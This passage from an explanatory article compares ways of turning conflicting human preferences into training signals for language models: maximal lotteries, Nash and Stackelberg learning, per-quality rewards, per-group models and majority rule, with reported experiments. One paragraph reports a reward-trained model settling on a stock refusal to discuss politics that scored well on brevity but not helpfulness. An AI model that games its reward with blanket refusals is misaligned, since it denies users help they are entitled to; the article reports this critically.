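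If a single response is optimal, it gets at least half the votes against every other response. Since there are no ties, it gets more than half and is a Condorcet winner. Conversely, a Condorcet winner beats any policy that sometimes gives a different response, so it is the only optimum. The optimum can't mix exactly two responses, because one of them beats the other and would therefore beat the mixture.

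Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference on the small language model Gemma 2 2B by asking it to choose red, green or blue. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons and trained one copy of the model with a reward and another with a method that approximates a maximal lottery.

| Simulated population | Reward training | Lottery training |
|---|---|---|
| 40% RGB, 60% BRG | almost always R | almost always B |
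| The same people, without G | almost always B | almost always B |
| One third each RGB, GBR and BRG | always one colour, G in this run | each colour about 33% of the time |

The results match the theory, but the model had only three one-word answers to choose from. With full-length responses, it would have to find a good mixture among far more possibilities.

Liu and colleagues see random choice as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the probabilities need not reflect how many people hold each view. On the square, c is the third annotator's favourite but has no chance of being chosen, while d is nobody's favourite and has a one-third chance. In the earlier population with 45% abc, 30% bca and 25% cab, the lottery gives a 50%, b 10% and c 40%. More people rank b first than c, yet b gets only a quarter of c's probability.

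A developer who wants the probabilities to match people's first choices could pick an annotator at random and use that person's favourite. On the square this gives a, b and c one third each. But a response most people strongly dislike will appear whenever the developer happens to pick one of its few supporters.

With any random method, two users who ask the same question can get different answers, and so can one user who asks twice. This may be fine for a poem, but Pásztor and colleagues consider it undesirable where people need consistent and reliable answers, and medical questions are a clear example.

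### A first answer and a follow-up

Stackelberg learning, which Pásztor and colleagues propose, also uses a preference model, but its two players move in turn. The Leader gives a response, and the Follower sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. Because the Follower looks for the strongest reply, the Leader's best choice is the response whose worst result against any other is least bad, and the Leader doesn't need to choose at random.

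In the population with 45% abc, 30% bca and 25% cab, the worst result for a is 45% of the votes, against c. The worst results for b and c are 30% and 25%, so the Leader gives a. On the square, every response's worst result is a 2–1 loss, so the Leader can give any of them. The Follower answers a with d, b with a, c with a or b, and d with b or c.

This is useful for people who keep asking for another response until they get one they like. If a user shares one of the three rankings in the ibuprofen profile, the table gives the chance that their favourite has appeared.

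| Responses seen | Maximal lottery | Leader, then Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 3 | 70% | 100% |

Unlike the lottery, which may repeat itself, the Follower moves around the cycle. This is an advantage only if the cycle contains the user's favourite. On the square, a Follower that always answers d with b produces the sequence a, d, b, a, so a user whose favourite is c will never see it unless the Leader starts with c.

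Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which human annotators score responses on five qualities. They trained a reward model for each quality and treated the five models as voters, counting brevity and simplicity in a response's favour. With 20 responses to each prompt, the resulting preferences contained cycles on 57% of the prompts. Cycles would be less common with fewer responses per prompt.

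They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with reward-based, Nash and Stackelberg methods. One model played both the Leader and the Follower, acting as the Follower when prompted to improve the previous answer. The five voters preferred the Follower's responses to the Nash model's in 59% of comparisons, and to the reward-based model's in 66%. The Leader's first answers did about as well as the Nash model's.

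The Follower had an advantage because it saw a first answer before writing its own. Letting the Nash model see its first answer before writing a second did not help, since the voters preferred the second only 49% of the time. The gain therefore seems to come from training the model to improve answers. However, the same five voters provided both the training signal and the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the results.

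The reward-based model had a more basic problem. It settled on a stock apology for being unable to discuss politics, and sampling more responses only produced the same apology. The apology did well on brevity and simplicity but badly on helpfulness and correctness.

The researchers also applied the method to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with a larger AI model giving the feedback. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval measures how well a model follows checkable instructions.

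| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.8% | 67.5% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 61.9% |

The Follower wrote the answers that the judge preferred most but followed instructions less reliably than the original model. Pásztor and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt, which includes the first answer, may have caused this, because the original model's IFEval score also fell when they used it as a Follower.

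### Asking about separate qualities

All the methods so far start from overall preferences. A developer could instead ask annotators about accuracy, length and caveats separately. This helps most with questions that have a correct answer. In the earlier example where only one annotator noticed a mistake in b, a separate accuracy check would have alerted the others to it and removed the cycle.

Qualities that depend on taste still need weights. On the square, a reward that adds points for brevity and for having no caveat always ranks a first and d last. The ranking is abcd if brevity gets more points and acbd if the lack of a caveat does. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, but where annotators disagree about priorities, it imposes the developer's. Preferring whichever response in a pair is better on more qualities avoids choosing weights but can bring cycles back, as it does on HelpSteer2.

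### Training for separate groups

A developer can also train a separate reward model for each group of annotators. A majority cycle requires at least three different rankings, so splitting the annotators on the square into two groups with at most two rankings each removes the cycle, even if many people hold each ranking. If one group has an odd number of people, and each ranks the responses abcd or bdac, the group's majority ranking is whichever of the two is more common.

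The groups have to reflect how people rank the responses. If the developer divides annotators by country, and each of the three rankings is equally common in every country, the majority still cycles within each one. The earlier procedure for finding the questions that divide annotators is a better starting point, though it requires complete rankings and a record of who gave each answer.

Majorities in smaller groups are also less reliable. If each of two groups is as evenly split as the whole population, the developer needs about twice as many annotators for the same confidence. The developer must then decide which model each user gets. People rarely say which group they belong to, and guessing from their age or location could give them answers based on a stereotype.

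### Letting users choose

It may be simpler to let users decide. On the square, one setting for length and another for caveats would give every user their favourite response without a vote. If the choices are hard to describe in advance, the model could show two or three responses and let the user pick. Pásztor and colleagues similarly note that developers usually train on the preferences of a population, while each response has to suit one person.

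Letting users choose settings works best when the response affects only the user. When someone requests instructions that could hurt other people, those people have an interest in the answer but can't change the settings, so developers still need a common rule for such cases. Users also can't choose settings for every kind of question, so developers need a default, which could be the majority's favourite.

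### Minorities and strength of feeling

Some critics object to majority rule even when the majority is consistent. Suppose three of five annotators slightly prefer response x because of its formatting, while the other two find it insulting. Then x wins 3–2, as it would if everyone cared equally. A model that follows this verdict will give x to everyone, including the 40% of users who may share the minority's view. Liu and colleagues warn that giving a single response can suppress minority preferences even when most people like it, especially on questions of opinion.

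Nash learning does not resolve this objection. When there is a Condorcet winner, the optimal policy always gives that response, even if the response wins every vote by only 51% to 49%. Standard reward training also tends towards a single response, so the problem isn't specific to majority rule.

Defenders of majority rule reply that it gives everyone an equal say. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only rule that always gives a result (which may be a tie), treats all voters alike and both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. A rule that lets the two annotators outvote the other three lacks at least one of these properties. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite an argument, dating back to Condorcet, that a response beating all the others represents the group best.

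Defenders also doubt that a developer can measure strength of feeling. One annotator's 9 out of 10 may reflect no more enthusiasm than another's 7, and if higher scores have more influence, annotators have a reason to exaggerate. In a vote between two responses, nobody gains by misreporting their preference. The Borda count does not solve the problem, because it measures how many responses an annotator ranks between two others, and that number depends on which responses the model happened to produce.

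These replies are weaker when the same people lose every time. If annotators disagree in different ways on different prompts, most of them will win some votes and lose others. But when one median graph of rankings describes their preferences on many prompts, the same median type decides all of them. If that graph is a line from the least to the most cautious annotator, the middle annotator's ranking always wins and the people at either end lose whenever they disagree with it, so the structure that prevents cycles can also create a permanent minority.

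One remedy is to protect minorities by excluding, before the vote, responses that would seriously harm or demean some users. These exclusions preserve the guarantee of a majority winner when it comes from the annotators' rankings, but on a tree of responses they can leave no majority winner. Someone also has to decide which harms justify an exclusion, and leaving that decision to the majority would defeat the purpose of protecting minorities.
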